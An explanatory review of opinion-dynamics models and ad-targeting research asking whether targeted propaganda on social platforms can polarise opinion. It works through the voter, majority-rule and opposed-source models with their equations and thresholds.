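# Can targeted propaganda on social platforms polarise opinion? Evidence from opinion models and persuasion experiments

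## What is targeted propaganda, and what would count as polarising opinion?

Targeted propaganda is political messaging that a sender aims at selected people to steer what they believe, with little regard for whether the message is true. Social platforms have made this targeting easier because they hold detailed records of who their users are and what they do. The European Union restricts the targeting of political ads, partly out of concern that it fragments public debate. Researchers study this concern through experiments on real people and through opinion models, which simulate many artificial people who influence one another by fixed rules while an outside source pushes a message at them.

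*Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues, 2021) starts from a joint declaration by four international officials for freedom of expression, who applied the word "propaganda" to statements that "demonstrate a reckless disregard for verifiable information". The paper's main example is Russia, which aimed ads at particular groups in the United States in order to sow discord. Opinion models do not represent whether a message is true, so their results about propaganda apply equally to lawful campaign ads and vaccination drives.

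### How a message reaches chosen users

Targeting means sending a message only to selected users, whom the sender may pick by traits, past behaviour, opinion or position in a network. Microtargeting narrows this to small groups or individuals, with messages chosen or written to fit them. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by Meta employees, describes how this works on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. An advertiser first describes an audience by demographics, interests, locations or behaviours, and also sets an objective, a budget and a bid.

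The platform then decides who in that audience sees the ad. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), a budget rarely covers everyone, so Facebook picks a subset based on both the advertiser's goal and its own interest in keeping users on the site. Each time a user could see an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. The winner is the ad with the highest total value, which combines the advertiser's bid with a prediction of how likely the user is to respond as the advertiser wants. The people who see an ad can therefore differ from those the advertiser specified. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) found in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* that populist parties' ads reached a more male audience even when the advertisers had not targeted by gender.

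When users comment on a post or share it, a feed that ranks by expected engagement may also show it to their contacts, including people the sender never selected. A covert campaign that posts through fake accounts and buys no ads depends entirely on this further distribution.

European law also distinguishes targeting techniques, which direct an ad only to certain people or exclude them, from ad-delivery techniques, which use automated processing of personal data to increase an ad's reach. For online political ads, it requires explicit consent to use personal data for either technique, and it bars profiling based on sensitive data such as political beliefs. According to the European Commission, the regulation applied in full from 10 October 2025. It does not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

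### What an opinion model consists of

An opinion model needs agents (simulated people), a format for their opinions, a network, an update rule and, for propaganda, an external source. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists the opinion formats in use. The simplest allows two values, yes or no, as in a referendum. Others use survey scales such as 0 to 10, or any number in an interval. The format limits what a model can find. If opinions can only be yes or no, for example, the model can show that two agents disagree but not by how much.

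The network determines who can influence whom. In a complete graph, every agent can meet every other, which keeps the mathematics manageable. More realistic networks have tight communities, or a few hubs with many links.

The update rule specifies how an agent's opinion changes after a message. For example, a person at +3 on a scale from −5 to +5 might receive a message at +1. Under assimilation, the person moves towards the message and becomes milder. Under repulsion, they move away from it, perhaps to +3.5. Under directional updating, they also move to +3.5, but because they accept the message's argument for the positive side and become more convinced. An observer who sees only the shift cannot tell whether the person rejected or accepted the message. This matters for interpreting experiments, which usually record shifts and seldom the reasons for them.

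The external source sends an opinion and never changes its own. Its influence strength is how often, or how heavily, agents follow it and not their peers. A small example puts the parts together. Let N agents each hold opinion A or B, on a complete graph, with a source that always sends A. The program repeats one step:

1. It picks an agent at random.
2. With probability p, the agent adopts A from the source.
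3. Otherwise the agent copies another agent, also picked at random.

Without the source this is the voter model, one of the oldest in the field. Call the share of agents with opinion A x. Copying between peers moves agents from A to B as often, on average, as from B to A, so its effects cancel, and only the source leaves a trace:

dx/dt = p(1 − x)

One sweep is N steps, so each agent gets one chance to update per sweep on average. With p = 0.05, the share holding B halves about every 14 sweeps, and the population ends in complete agreement on A. With a weaker source, the population reaches the same agreement more slowly. In other models, agents follow a majority vote in a small discussion group instead of copying one peer, and the outcome also depends on the population's initial opinions.

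Most models are harder to solve than this one, so researchers usually simulate them. They set the starting opinions, run the simulation until the overall pattern stops changing or a time limit passes, and repeat this many times because chance affects each run. Even small procedural choices, such as whether to update all agents at once or one by one, may change the result.

A plot with two peaks can also mislead newcomers, because it looks like a divided society even when nearly everyone agrees at any given moment. Starnini and colleagues simulate the voter model with 500 agents and no source, where agents occasionally switch opinion spontaneously at a rate ε. At ε = 1/2000, a histogram of how many agents hold opinion A over a long run has two peaks, one near 0 and one near 500, because the population flips from one near-consensus to the other. At ε = 1/50, the histogram has a single peak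 at 250, which means the population is split down the middle. The change happens at εN = 1, where N is the number of agents, so with the lower switching rate and 50,000 agents, the same model would stay near half and half. A result from a few hundred agents therefore may not hold on a platform with millions of users.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Physicists often call that half-and-half state "polarized". Political scientists use the word differently, which causes much confusion about what the models show. The table gives one small population for each outcome found in the models and experiments. Numbers such as "at 7" are on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral.

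| Outcome | Opinions of 100 people | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 100 at 7 | spread 0 |
| Majority dominance | 80 hold A, 20 hold B, and the shares stay there | majority margin 0.6 |
| Even split | 50 hold A, 50 hold B | majority margin 0 |
| Fragmentation | 30 at 2, 40 at 5, 30 at 8 | spread 0.46, three clusters |
| Extremeness | 80 at 10, 20 at 9 | spread 0.08, average distance from neutral 4.8 |
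| Polarisation | 45 at 1, 10 at 5, 45 at 9 | spread 0.76 |
| Affective polarisation | Two parties of 50, each with 25 at 4 and 25 at 6; members rate their own party 8 out of 10 for warmth and the other 2 | spread 0.20, warmth gap 6 |

The majority margin, M, is the absolute difference between the shares of two opinions. It equals 1 at consensus and 0 at an even split. Spread is the standard deviation of opinions, rescaled so that 1 is the largest possible value:

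spread = 2 / (highest − lowest point of the scale) × √(Σ pₖ(xₖ − x̄)²)

In this formula, pₖ is the share of people at point xₖ and x̄ is the average opinion. Spread reaches 1 only when half the population sits at each end. An even scatter over all eleven points scores 0.63, and Starnini and colleagues suggest using an even scatter as the dividing line between populations that lean towards consensus and polarised ones.

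An even split in a two-opinion model does not show that people form two distant or hostile camps. Suppose 50 people stand at 4 on the scale and 50 at 6, and a referendum forces them to vote no or yes. The majority margin is 0. It would also be 0 if 50 people stood at 0 and 50 at 10. Spread is 0.2 in the first population and 1 in the second, but a two-opinion model records only which side each person is on. The two halves may not be lasting camps either. In the model with spontaneous switching, agents keep changing sides while the totals stay near 50 to 50, much like undecided voters in a close election.

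Opinions can also be extreme without being divided. In the table's example, everyone holds nearly the same strong view. Psychologists use "group polarisation" for a discussion group that moves together towards a more extreme position, which may leave its members agreeing more than before.

Affective polarisation concerns how much people like their own side and dislike the other. The two parties in the table dislike each other even though their opinions span the same range. Most opinion models have no variable for dislike, so they cannot show it rising or falling. A finding about the distance between opinions is not direct evidence about dislike.

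Researchers agree that polarisation is lowest when everyone shares one opinion and highest when two equal blocs hold opinions at opposite ends of the scale. Between these extremes, reasonable measures conflict. Fifty people at 3 and fifty at 7 have a spread of 0.40, less than the fragmented, three-cluster population in the table, although the fragmented population has its largest group in the centre and this one has nobody there. A measure of dispersion therefore ranks the fragmented population as more divided, while a measure of how cleanly people fall into two groups ranks it as less divided. There is no agreed standard for choosing between them, so a claim that propaganda "polarises" opinion should say which measure it uses.

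Propaganda polarises opinion only if people end up further apart than they would have been without it. Many simulations begin with opinions mixed at random, and their agents would drift into agreement if left alone. Propaganda that stops this drift preserves existing disagreement. That may be politically important, but it is a weaker effect than pushing moderate people towards opposite ends, and telling the two apart requires more than the model's final state.

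### Four ways outside messages could divide a population

The source in the toy model above produced unanimity because it had no rival, it sent everyone the same message, and the agents always yielded to it. If we relax these assumptions, opinion can divide in four ways.

Competition between senders is one way disagreement can persist. If two senders push opposite opinions without pause, each keeps winning back agents that the other has converted, so neither converts everyone. The same thing happens when the senders are stubborn agents within the population, who influence others but never change their own minds. Disagreement then persists even though no one dislikes or avoids anyone. In a two-opinion model, this can produce at most a lasting mixture of the two opinions, with an even split if the senders are equally strong.

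Opinion could also divide when a platform, or a sender using its tools, shows people more of what they already favour, so that a user who has mostly expressed A sees A while a neighbour who leans to B sees B. Early leanings then harden, even if they arose by chance and nobody running the system has a political aim. Where people update directionally, these agreeable messages would also push each side towards more extreme views. Starnini and colleagues conclude that personalisation tends to increase polarisation in models, but they don't draw a general conclusion because the result depends on how the algorithm works and how agents respond.

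A single message may be enough to polarise opinion if it persuades only people whose views are already near it. Modellers call this rule bounded confidence, meaning that people ignore opinions beyond a set distance from their own. If a message is at 9 on the 0-to-10 scale and people heed only opinions within 3 points of their own, someone at 6 listens and, after enough exposure, reaches 9, while someone at 5 never listens. The two began 1 point apart and finish 4 points apart, too far to influence each other. Peers can change this result, since the person at 6 may draw the person at 5 along before moving out of range, and the speed of the move then determines how many people are left behind. Such models usually produce fragmentation into clusters, and the number of clusters depends on how wide the bounds are.

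Finally, the message may repel some of its recipients. Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard introduced a rule for this in 2005, which Starnini and colleagues treat as the classical case. Opinions closer than one threshold attract, and opinions further apart than a second, larger threshold push each other away. If a message sits at 9, the repulsion threshold is 5, and each exposure shifts a person by a tenth of their distance from the message, then a recipient at 7 moves up to 7.2 and one at 2 moves down to 1.3. The gap between them grows from 5 points to 5.9 after one message, even without a rival sender or a personalised feed. This requires a strong psychological assumption, that people move away from distant views rather than ignoring them. Unlike bounded confidence, repulsion can also drive opinions beyond the range in which they started.

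## What happens when propaganda is pushed at small discussion groups?

In a model where people in small discussion groups adopt the majority opinion, outside propaganda can keep a population evenly split only if it pushes both opinions equally and overrides at least a third of all discussions. If the propaganda favours either opinion, one opinion ends up in the lead, but when the propaganda is weak, this may not be the one it favours. The model, from *Directed propaganda in the majority-rule model* (Forgerini, Crokidakis and Carvalho, 2023), adds propaganda to an older model of public debate.

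### Galam's majority rule

*Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry* (2002), by the physicist Serge Galam, presents a majority-rule model of people who meet a few at a time in offices, houses, bars and restaurants. Everyone is equally persuasive, and each group adopts the opinion that most of its members held on arrival. The groups then break up and new ones form at random.

With groups of three, the mathematics is short. Let f be the share of agents who hold opinion +1. A random group contains three of them with probability f³ and exactly two with probability 3f²(1 − f). Either way the whole group leaves with +1, so one round of discussion turns f into

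f³ + 3f²(1 − f) = 3f² − 2f³

If 60% of people hold +1 and each group of three adopts its majority view, a random group has a 0.216 probability of containing three +1 members and a 0.432 probability of containing two, so support rises to 64.8% after one round. Initial support of 55% grows to 74% after four rounds and 99.9% after eight. Whichever opinion starts above the 50% tipping point ends in consensus, because members of the minority are more often outnumbered in their groups.

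Groups with an even number of members can tie, and Galam assumes that a tied group keeps the status quo. As a result, a reform needs about 77% initial support to win in groups of four and about 65% in groups of six. In one mixture of group sizes from one to six, a reform that starts with 70% support loses its majority in the sixth round and has no supporters left after the eleventh. This happens without any propaganda, so it serves as a baseline for the effects of an external source below.

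The term "full polarization" has two meanings in this literature. When Galam writes that discussion drives the population to "full polarization", he means that everyone ends up on one side, whereas Forgerini and colleagues use the phrase for a population divided exactly in half.

### Adding a source

Forgerini and colleagues wanted a simple stand-in for the algorithms that direct advertising on social platforms. Their agents form a complete graph, and the program repeats four steps:

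1. It picks three agents at random as a discussion group.
2. It sets the source's message for that group, which is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.
3. With probability q, all three agents adopt the message, whatever they thought before.
4. Otherwise the three follow their own majority.

Here q is the influence strength and p describes the balance of the messages. A source with p = 1 always pushes +1, and one with p = 0.5 pushes each side half the time.

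The long-run outcome follows from comparing a group before and after a step. Before it, the group contains 3f holders of +1 on average. If the source prevails, the group afterwards contains three of them with probability p and none otherwise, which averages 3p. If the majority prevails, the average is 3(3f² − 2f³). The population stops drifting when the average after the step equals the average before it, and dividing by three gives

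qp + (1 − q)(3f² − 2f³) = f

This rearranges to the cubic equation in the paper:

2(q − 1)f³ − 3(q − 1)f² − f + pq = 0

Forgerini and colleagues reach the same result with a longer derivation. They list every way a group of three can change, from one agent switching opinion to all three switching, and require the gains and losses to cancel.

At q = 1, nobody listens to their peers. The cubic reduces to f = p, so opinion matches the mix of messages people receive, and the majority margin is M = |2p − 1|. If a source sends +1 in 80% of cases, +1 ends with 80% support and a margin of 0.6. Discussion increases that support. With the same source and a population that starts evenly divided, the cubic gives about 88% support at q = 0.5 and 98% at q = 0.1. A source that consistently favours one opinion therefore gets a more lopsided result when people mostly listen to each other, as long as that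 opinion did not start too far behind.

### A source that pushes both sides equally

It helps to rewrite the cubic in terms of the signed margin m, the share holding +1 minus the share holding −1. Since f = (1 + m)/2, the equation becomes

(1 − q)m³ − (1 − 3q)m − 2q(2p − 1) = 0

For p = 0.5 the last term vanishes. One solution is m = 0, an even split. The others satisfy m² = (1 − 3q)/(1 − q), so the majority margin is

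M = √((1 − 3q)/(1 − q))

This exists only for q up to 1/3. (The paper prints the formula with q − 1 in the denominator, which makes it negative, so readers should take the absolute value.)

| Influence strength q | Majority margin M | Larger and smaller camp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% and 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.5% and 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 94% and 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 85% and 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 69% and 31% |
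| 1/3 or more | 0 | 50% and 50% |

Forgerini and colleagues emphasise that even slight propaganda prevents consensus. This is true of any source that sends both messages, because it keeps converting a few people back. But at q = 0.01 the dissenting minority is only half a percent of the population, and few observers would call such a society divided.

The threshold of 1/3 is the point where two opposing effects balance. Near an even split, one round of majority discussion enlarges a small lead by half, so 51% becomes 51.5%. A balanced source that captures a fraction q of the groups erases the lead in those groups, leaving 1 − q of it overall. The lead grows if 1.5 × (1 − q) is greater than 1, which requires q below 1/3, and shrinks if q is above 1/3.

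The same contest arises without propaganda. Oestereich, Pires and colleagues (2023), in *Phase transition in the Galam's majority-rule model with information-mediated independence*, studied agents who sometimes ignore their group and choose an opinion at random. Their formula also puts the threshold at 1/3. If the independent agents can see the overall state of opinion, as they might in a poll, the threshold rises when they lean towards the leading opinion (to 1/2 for a moderate lean) and falls when they lean against it. Galam (2026), in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, obtains the even split from contrarians, agents who leave a discussion with the opposite of its majority view. One contrarian in six agents is enough, and his equation matches the one above exactly if q is twice the share of contrarians. A balanced source thus has the same effect on the totals as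 random indecision or habitual disagreement, so an observer could not infer from a 50–50 split alone that propaganda had caused it.

As in the voter model with spontaneous switching, agents keep moving between the two halves. At the threshold, if every agent joins one group per round, a third of the population changes its opinion each round. Half of these agents switch because the source contradicted them, and half because both of their discussion partners did. Galam describes the split as "not frozen but fluid" and points out that a trivial counting error could decide a vote held in such a population.

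If q exceeds 1/3, the balanced source also breaks up an existing consensus. When everyone starts at +1 and q = 0.5, support for +1 falls to 75% after one round and about 57% after five. Muslim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-disordering dynamics of the q-voter model under random external bias*, calculated how long this takes in a closely related model. In theirs, an agent either follows the source or consults a small panel of others and switches only if they all disagree with it. With a panel of two, this amounts to Galam's rule, since a member of a group of three switches only when both of the others disagree with it. The time to dissolve a consensus grows with the logarithm of the population. At an influence strength of 0.5, their formula gives about 18 sweeps for ten thousand agents and 28 for a million. Size therefore offers a large platform little protection in this model, though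 the process becomes extremely slow close to the threshold.

### When the source is uneven, the starting opinion matters

Few real campaigns would push both sides with exactly equal force. Forgerini and colleagues claim that whenever p differs from 0.5, the cubic has one real solution and two complex ones, which have no social meaning. If that were right, an uneven source would always lead the population to a single outcome, whatever people believed beforehand.

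A numerical case shows that the claim is wrong. Let q = 0.1 and p = 0.4, so that the source favours −1 in 60% of its messages. The equation for the margin is then

0.9m³ − 0.7m + 0.04 = 0

and it has three real solutions, at m = −0.91, 0.06 and 0.85. They correspond to 4.5%, 52.9% and 92.6% of agents holding +1. The outer two are stable, and the middle one is the tipping point. If 50% hold +1 at the start, the population moves to the lower state and −1 dominates, as the source intends. If 55% hold +1, the population moves to the upper state, and +1 keeps more than nine-tenths of the agents even though most of the propaganda is against it.

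The general condition for three real solutions is

(1 − 3q)³ > 27q²(1 − q)(2p − 1)²

With p = 0.4, it holds up to q of about 0.22. Muslim and colleagues obtain the same cubic for panels of two or three, and confirm that two stable states can coexist when the source is uneven. They note that with a 60–40 tilt, three steady states may persist even at an influence strength of 0.2.

Simulations that start from an even split, as Forgerini and colleagues describe, could miss the second state. At the tipping point, a majority always holds the opinion that the source does not favour, so an evenly divided population always moves towards the source's side. The other opinion's majority can hold out only if it is already established at the start.

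Their conclusion about the even split still holds after the correction, since m = 0 solves the equation only if p = 0.5 or q = 0. But the correction changes how opinion shifts. Suppose +1 has a settled majority and a source with p = 0.4 gradually increases its influence. The majority shrinks slowly to about 69% as q approaches 0.22. Just above that value, a stable +1 majority is no longer possible, and the share holding +1 falls to about 12%. Forgerini and colleagues report no transition for uneven sources, but in the corrected equation a slight increase in influence near this value reverses the majority. Reducing q slightly afterwards does not restore the old majority, because the share holding +1 is now well below the tipping point.

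Propaganda that favours one opinion more strongly can overturn a larger initial majority. In one simulation by Muslim and colleagues, 70% of ten thousand agents began with opinion +1, the source pushed −1 seven times in ten, and the influence strength was 0.2. The population settled with about 7% holding +1.

### One fixed message against an existing majority

When propaganda repeats only one message (p = 1), consensus on +1 is always a steady state, because once everyone holds that opinion, neither the source nor any group discussion can change it. According to Forgerini and colleagues, a source that favours only one opinion leads to this consensus, but the cubic shows that a weak source may fail to produce it.

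For p = 1, the average change in f per round is

(1 − f) × [q + (1 − q)f(2f − 1)]

When +1 is a minority, f(2f − 1) is negative and represents the pull of discussion against the source. That pull is strongest at f = 1/4, where it equals −1/8. The source can therefore carry a population from no support at all to consensus only if q is greater than (1 − q)/8, which means q greater than 1/9. Below 1/9, an opposing majority can survive indefinitely in a very large population. The tipping point and the level at which support stalls are

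f = ¼ × [1 ± √((1 − 9q)/(1 − q))]

with the plus sign for the tipping point. The paper does not report these values, which are calculations from its equation.

| Influence strength q | Starting support needed for +1 to win | Support for +1 if it starts below that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 47.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| above 1/9 | none | consensus on +1 |

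At q = 0.02, the source changes the outcome only when the contest is close. An opinion that starts at 49% wins with the source's help and would lose without it. One that starts at 45% still loses, and the source's only lasting effect is a minority of about 2% who hold it. Galam's tie rule moved the tipping point much further, to 77% in groups of four. Persuasion experiments on real people are needed to estimate a realistic value of q.

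When q is just above 1/9, the source wins, but support grows slowly for many rounds before rising quickly. If q = 0.12 and nobody holds +1 at the start, support reaches 25% in about ten rounds, passes 50% only in round 26, and exceeds 99% six rounds later. Someone judging the campaign at round 15 would see 29% support and little movement. Early results would look rather similar at q = 0.1, where support stalls permanently at about 17%.

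These thresholds assume a very large population. In a finite one, a run of chance meetings can push support past the tipping point, and Muslim and colleagues treat eventual consensus on the source's side as certain. This may happen quickly in a group of 50, but on a large platform it takes so long that the opposing majority is effectively permanent.

The threshold of 1/9 also depends on when people listen to the source. In the directed-propaganda model, the source can override even a unanimous group. In *Mass media and its impact on opinion dynamics* (Muslim, NQZ and Khalif, 2023), an agent can follow the media only if its panel of peers is split. A source that starts with 1% support then needs an influence strength of about 0.50 to win with panels of two, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four. When supporters are rare, a panel of k people includes one with a probability of about k times their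 share, so larger panels are less often unanimous and give the source more chances to persuade. New converts outnumber the supporters lost to unanimous opposition only if the influence strength is above 1/k.

The full set of outcomes for the directed-propaganda model is as follows.

| Source's messages | Influence strength q | Outcome in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0 | Consensus on the opinion that starts with a majority |
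| All +1 | below 1/9 | Consensus on +1 if it starts above the tipping point, otherwise a majority for −1 |
| All +1 | above 1/9 | Consensus on +1 |
| 60% are +1 | below about 0.22 | Majority dominance by either opinion, depending on the start |
| 60% are +1 | above about 0.22 | Majority dominance by +1 |
| Half are +1 | below 1/3 | Majority dominance by either opinion |
| Half are +1 | 1/3 or more | Even split |

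### How much targeting is in the model?

The even split occupies a small part of this table, and a slight imbalance in the messages can upset it. Suppose 51% of the messages favour +1, whether they come from a sender trying to sow discord or from two rival senders with nearly equal budgets. At q = 0.34, just past the threshold, the population settles at about 62% to 38%, because discussion magnifies the imbalance. The result approaches the source's own mix only when the influence is much stronger, for example 52% to 48% at q = 0.5. A sender who wanted to keep a society evenly divided would have to match its opponents' efforts closely or have enough influence to outweigh ordinary conversation.

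A more basic problem is that the propaganda is not "directed" at particular people. The program draws each group at random, and the message does not depend on who is in the group or what its members believe. None of the four steps represents an advertiser or a platform's delivery system selecting an audience. Capturing three people together also does not change the average outcome. The model of Muslim and colleagues, in which the source influences one person at a time, leads to the same cubic. Group capture makes individual runs noisier because three agents move at once, but the thresholds are the same as for a broadcast that reaches random individuals.

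The parameter q combines the share of groups the source reaches with how often it prevails in them, which a campaign manager would consider separately. A value of 0.1 could mean that the source reaches every group and prevails one time in ten, or that it reaches one group in ten and always prevails. The model treats these cases as identical. Finding an audience that is easier to persuade would raise q, but the equation does not account for the possibility that such people may also talk mostly to each other.

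The general pattern depends less on random mixing than it might seem. *Opinion formation under mass media influence on the Barabasi-Albert network* (2024) tests a panel model with one-sided media on a network where a few hubs have many links. Without media, the tipping point is again 50%. It shifts as the media grow stronger and disappears at an influence strength of 0.35. This threshold strength is lower for larger panels, much as it is when everyone can meet everyone. The result is evidence that a tipping point survives on an uneven network, but it does not address targeting, because the media in the model do not select the hubs.

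Gimenez, Reinaudi and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion evolution in the presence of constant propaganda*, come closer to testing targeted propaganda, because they vary which agents it reaches. Their agents sit on a square lattice and copy their neighbours as in the voter model, so no majority rule protects a leading opinion. The researchers also include a "social temperature", the physicists' term for the amount of randomness in people's choices. They first exposed the whole population to a constant message and varied its strength, the temperature and the probability of copying. They then confined the message to a subset of agents and compared several arrangements of the targets.

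The propaganda had its greatest effect when its targets were scattered at random across the lattice. When the targets formed compact patches or stripes, the effect depended on their size. This is probably because a scattered target has mostly unexposed neighbours, who may copy the new opinion, whereas the neighbours of an agent in the middle of a large patch receive the propaganda anyway. If so, a sender who concentrates on one tightly connected community directs much of the propaganda at people who would have influenced each other.

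Gimenez and colleagues show that, on a lattice, two campaigns with the same message and the same number of targets can affect a population differently simply because of where those targets sit. This result does not carry over directly to the model of Forgerini and colleagues, which uses a complete graph. Every agent there is equally close to every other, so no set of targets is more scattered than another of the same size. A lattice also does not resemble a platform very closely, because it has no hubs and each agent has only a few fixed neighbours.

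## When do opposed sources keep a population divided?

Two opposed sources can keep a population divided with very little influence if people copy one another at random, but they need far more if people follow majorities. If opinions are positions on a scale, opposed sources may draw everyone to the middle unless each source reaches a different audience.

### Why copying ends in agreement

In the voter model, agents copy the opinions of random neighbours. On a complete graph with no source, the share holding opinion A has no drift, meaning it is as likely to rise as to fall at each step. It wanders until it reaches 0% or 100%, where nobody is left to copy a different opinion from, and a finite population must eventually reach one of these ends. Because there is no drift, the probability that everyone ends up holding A equals A's starting share, so an opinion that starts with 30% support wins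 in 30% of runs.

Bhat and Redner (2019), in *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources*, put the average time to consensus at 1.386N for N voters who start evenly divided, where one unit of time is N/2 updates. Ten thousand voters who each reconsidered their opinion once a day would therefore take about 19 years on average to agree. The time also depends on the network. According to Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, it grows as N² when voters are connected in a line, and more slowly than N when a few hubs have very many links.

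### One source

Bhat and Redner add news sources with fixed opinions, each linked to a subset of the voters. The link density ℓ is the share of voters whom a source reaches. When a linked voter chooses whom to copy, the source has weight s and each neighbour has weight 1 − s. (The paper writes p for s, but p already stands for the balance of messages in the directed-propaganda model.) A source with s = 0.5 therefore counts as one extra neighbour, and a source with s = 0.8 counts as four. Averaged over the whole population, a source is worth

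α = sℓ / (1 − s)

neighbours. The paper's abstract describes s as the probability that a voter consults a news source rather than a neighbour, which is easy to misread. The rule compares the source with a single neighbour, and on a complete graph each voter has N − 1 of them. With α = 1 and ten thousand voters, a voter follows the source in only about one update in ten thousand.

A single source eventually brings everyone to its opinion. The population may agree on the opposite opinion for a while, but the source eventually converts a voter and opinions start shifting again. If 10% of 128 voters start on the source's side, the chance that the population first reaches consensus on that side is 10% without the source. With the source, Bhat and Redner's formula gives 59% at α = 1 and 93% at α = 2.

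A weak source can delay agreement even though it makes the result more predictable. From an even split, the average time to the first consensus on either side is 1.386N without a source, 2.125N at α = 1 and 1.386N again at α = 2. The delay is probably because a weak source keeps pulling the population back from consensus on the opposite opinion, where many runs would otherwise have ended early. Agreement comes quickly only if voters almost ignore each other. The time is then about 2 ln N, which is 18 units for ten thousand voters, compared with nearly 14,000 without a source.

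### Two opposed sources

Now suppose that one source always sends A, the other always sends B, and both have the same α. Copying between voters still produces no drift, so the only steady force comes from the sources:

dx/dt = α(1 − 2x) / (2N)

Here x is the share holding A. The expression is positive when A is the minority and negative when A is the majority, so the sources always pull the population towards 50:50. Chance also changes x, and α determines which effect is stronger. Over a long run, the probability of a share x is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(α − 1). If α is below 1, the population spends most of its time close to one consensus or the other. If α is 1, every division is equally likely, and if α is above 1, an even split is the most likely state.

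Bhat and Redner call this last state "politically polarized". It is an even split between two opinions, though only a rough one just above the threshold. At α = 2, the share holding A is between 40% and 60% only about 30% of the time, while at α = 50 it typically stays within 5 percentage points of 50%.

To reach consensus, the population has to drift there by chance against the pull of the sources. Bhat and Redner compare this to a particle climbing out of a valley whose lowest point is a 50:50 split. The height of the climb is α ln N, and the average waiting time grows exponentially with the height, so for α above 1 it grows as N^α. For α below 1, chance outweighs the pull, and the time grows only in proportion to N, as it does without sources. Moving from consensus to an even split is downhill and takes a time proportional to N unless the sources are extremely weak.

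Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and two opposed sources, each with s = 0.8 and each reaching a random half of the users. Then α = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 2. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for this population at several values of α, in the same half-sweep units.

| α of each source | From an even split to consensus | From consensus to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24,000 | 25,000 |
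| 1 | 85,000 | 14,000 |
| 1.5 | 900,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 16.7 million | 8,000 |

If users reconsidered once a day, the sources at α = 2 would take about 11 years to turn a unanimous population into an evenly divided one, and the population would then need about 23,000 years to return to consensus. A user linked to one source would follow it about once in seven years.

Eleven years is slow for a campaign, and with α fixed, a platform with a million users would need a hundred times longer. But α grows with the platform if the sources decide a constant share of updates. If the two sources together decide 1% of all updates, α is about 50 for ten thousand users and 5,000 for a million. The larger camp's lead then halves about every 69 sweeps regardless of the platform's size, and consensus is practically unreachable. In the majority-rule model, by contrast, balanced propaganda has to override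 a third of all discussions to produce an even split. The voter model is much easier to divide because a minority opinion in it has no disadvantage beyond its numbers, so the sources have only chance to overcome.

For the same reason, discussion does not magnify an imbalance between the sources. If one source has three times the α of the other, support for its opinion averages 75%. The time to consensus then depends on the weaker source, since the population escapes on the side where less is holding it back. In their shorter paper, *Opinion Formation under Antagonistic Influences* (2019), Bhat and Redner give the exponent as the smaller of the two values of α. (The longer paper adds 1 to the list of values from which to take the minimum, but its own simulation with α at 1.5 and 2 shows a time growing as N^1.5.)

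### A source for each community

On a complete graph, it makes little difference which voters the sources reach. Bhat and Redner's simulations gave nearly identical results whether the sources were linked to random voters or to two separate audiences. The choice of audience matters more when the population has communities. Their second network has two groups of N voters, with links between all voters in the same group but only C links between the groups. One source reaches only the first group, and the opposing source reaches only the second.

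The population then tends towards a state in which each group agrees unanimously with its own source. For this state to break down, a voter first has to copy someone across one of the few links. That voter is now alone among N − 1 neighbours who disagree, and the local source is also pushing the other way, so the new opinion usually dies out. Consensus requires one such intrusion to spread through an entire group. When C is small compared with N, the average time grows as

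- N²/C if α is below 1
- N^(1 + α)/C if α is above 1

Halving the number of cross-links therefore doubles the expected duration of the division. In groups of ten thousand, raising α from below 1 to 2 makes it roughly ten thousand times longer. These figures come from growth rates, so they are more useful for comparing cases than for predicting how long a division will last.

The division takes much less time to form than to dissolve. Weak sources can create disagreement as well as preserve it. If everyone starts with the same opinion, the groups reach opposite opinions after about 3N + 2N/α time units, or 70,000 for groups of ten thousand at α = 0.5.

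The majority margin is 0 in this state, as it is in an even split on the complete graph, but here people keep the same opinion for long periods, and nearly everyone they meet agrees with them. Bhat and Redner observed this in simulations with 128 voters per group and about 11 cross-links, where the two groups spent most of their time near unanimity on opposite sides. Their network fixes the communities and each source's audience in advance, so they did not ask how a sender would identify such communities or why the two sources would divide the audience this way.

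### Stubborn agents

The opposition can also come from stubborn agents inside the population, whom physicists often call zealots. On a complete graph, Z stubborn agents on one side have the same effect as a source with α = Z, because each counts as one neighbour to everyone else.

Mobilia and colleagues found that when both sides have equal numbers of zealots, opinion fluctuates around 50:50, and the size of the fluctuations depends on the number of zealots, not their share of the population. With 100 on each side, the split stays within about 7 percentage points of half 95% of the time, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. If the numbers are unequal, average support matches the balance of the zealots, so 120 against 60 gives an average split of two-thirds to one-third.

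The result suggests that a few hundred committed people could divide a country, but how long this takes depends on their share of the population. A lead shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/z sweeps, where z is the total share of zealots. With 200 zealots, this is 50 sweeps in a population of ten thousand and 50,000 sweeps in a population of ten million. Mobilia and colleagues plot their simulated margins beside those of American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, and the fluctuations look similar. This is weak evidence for zealots, since a balanced pair of outside sources would produce the same curves.

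Distance can also limit a zealot's influence. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia placed one biased agent on infinite lattices. Its neighbours could sway it, but it kept returning to its favoured opinion. On a line or a flat grid it eventually won everyone over, although on the grid the remaining disagreement faded extremely slowly. In three or more dimensions its influence declined with distance, and it barely affected most agents.

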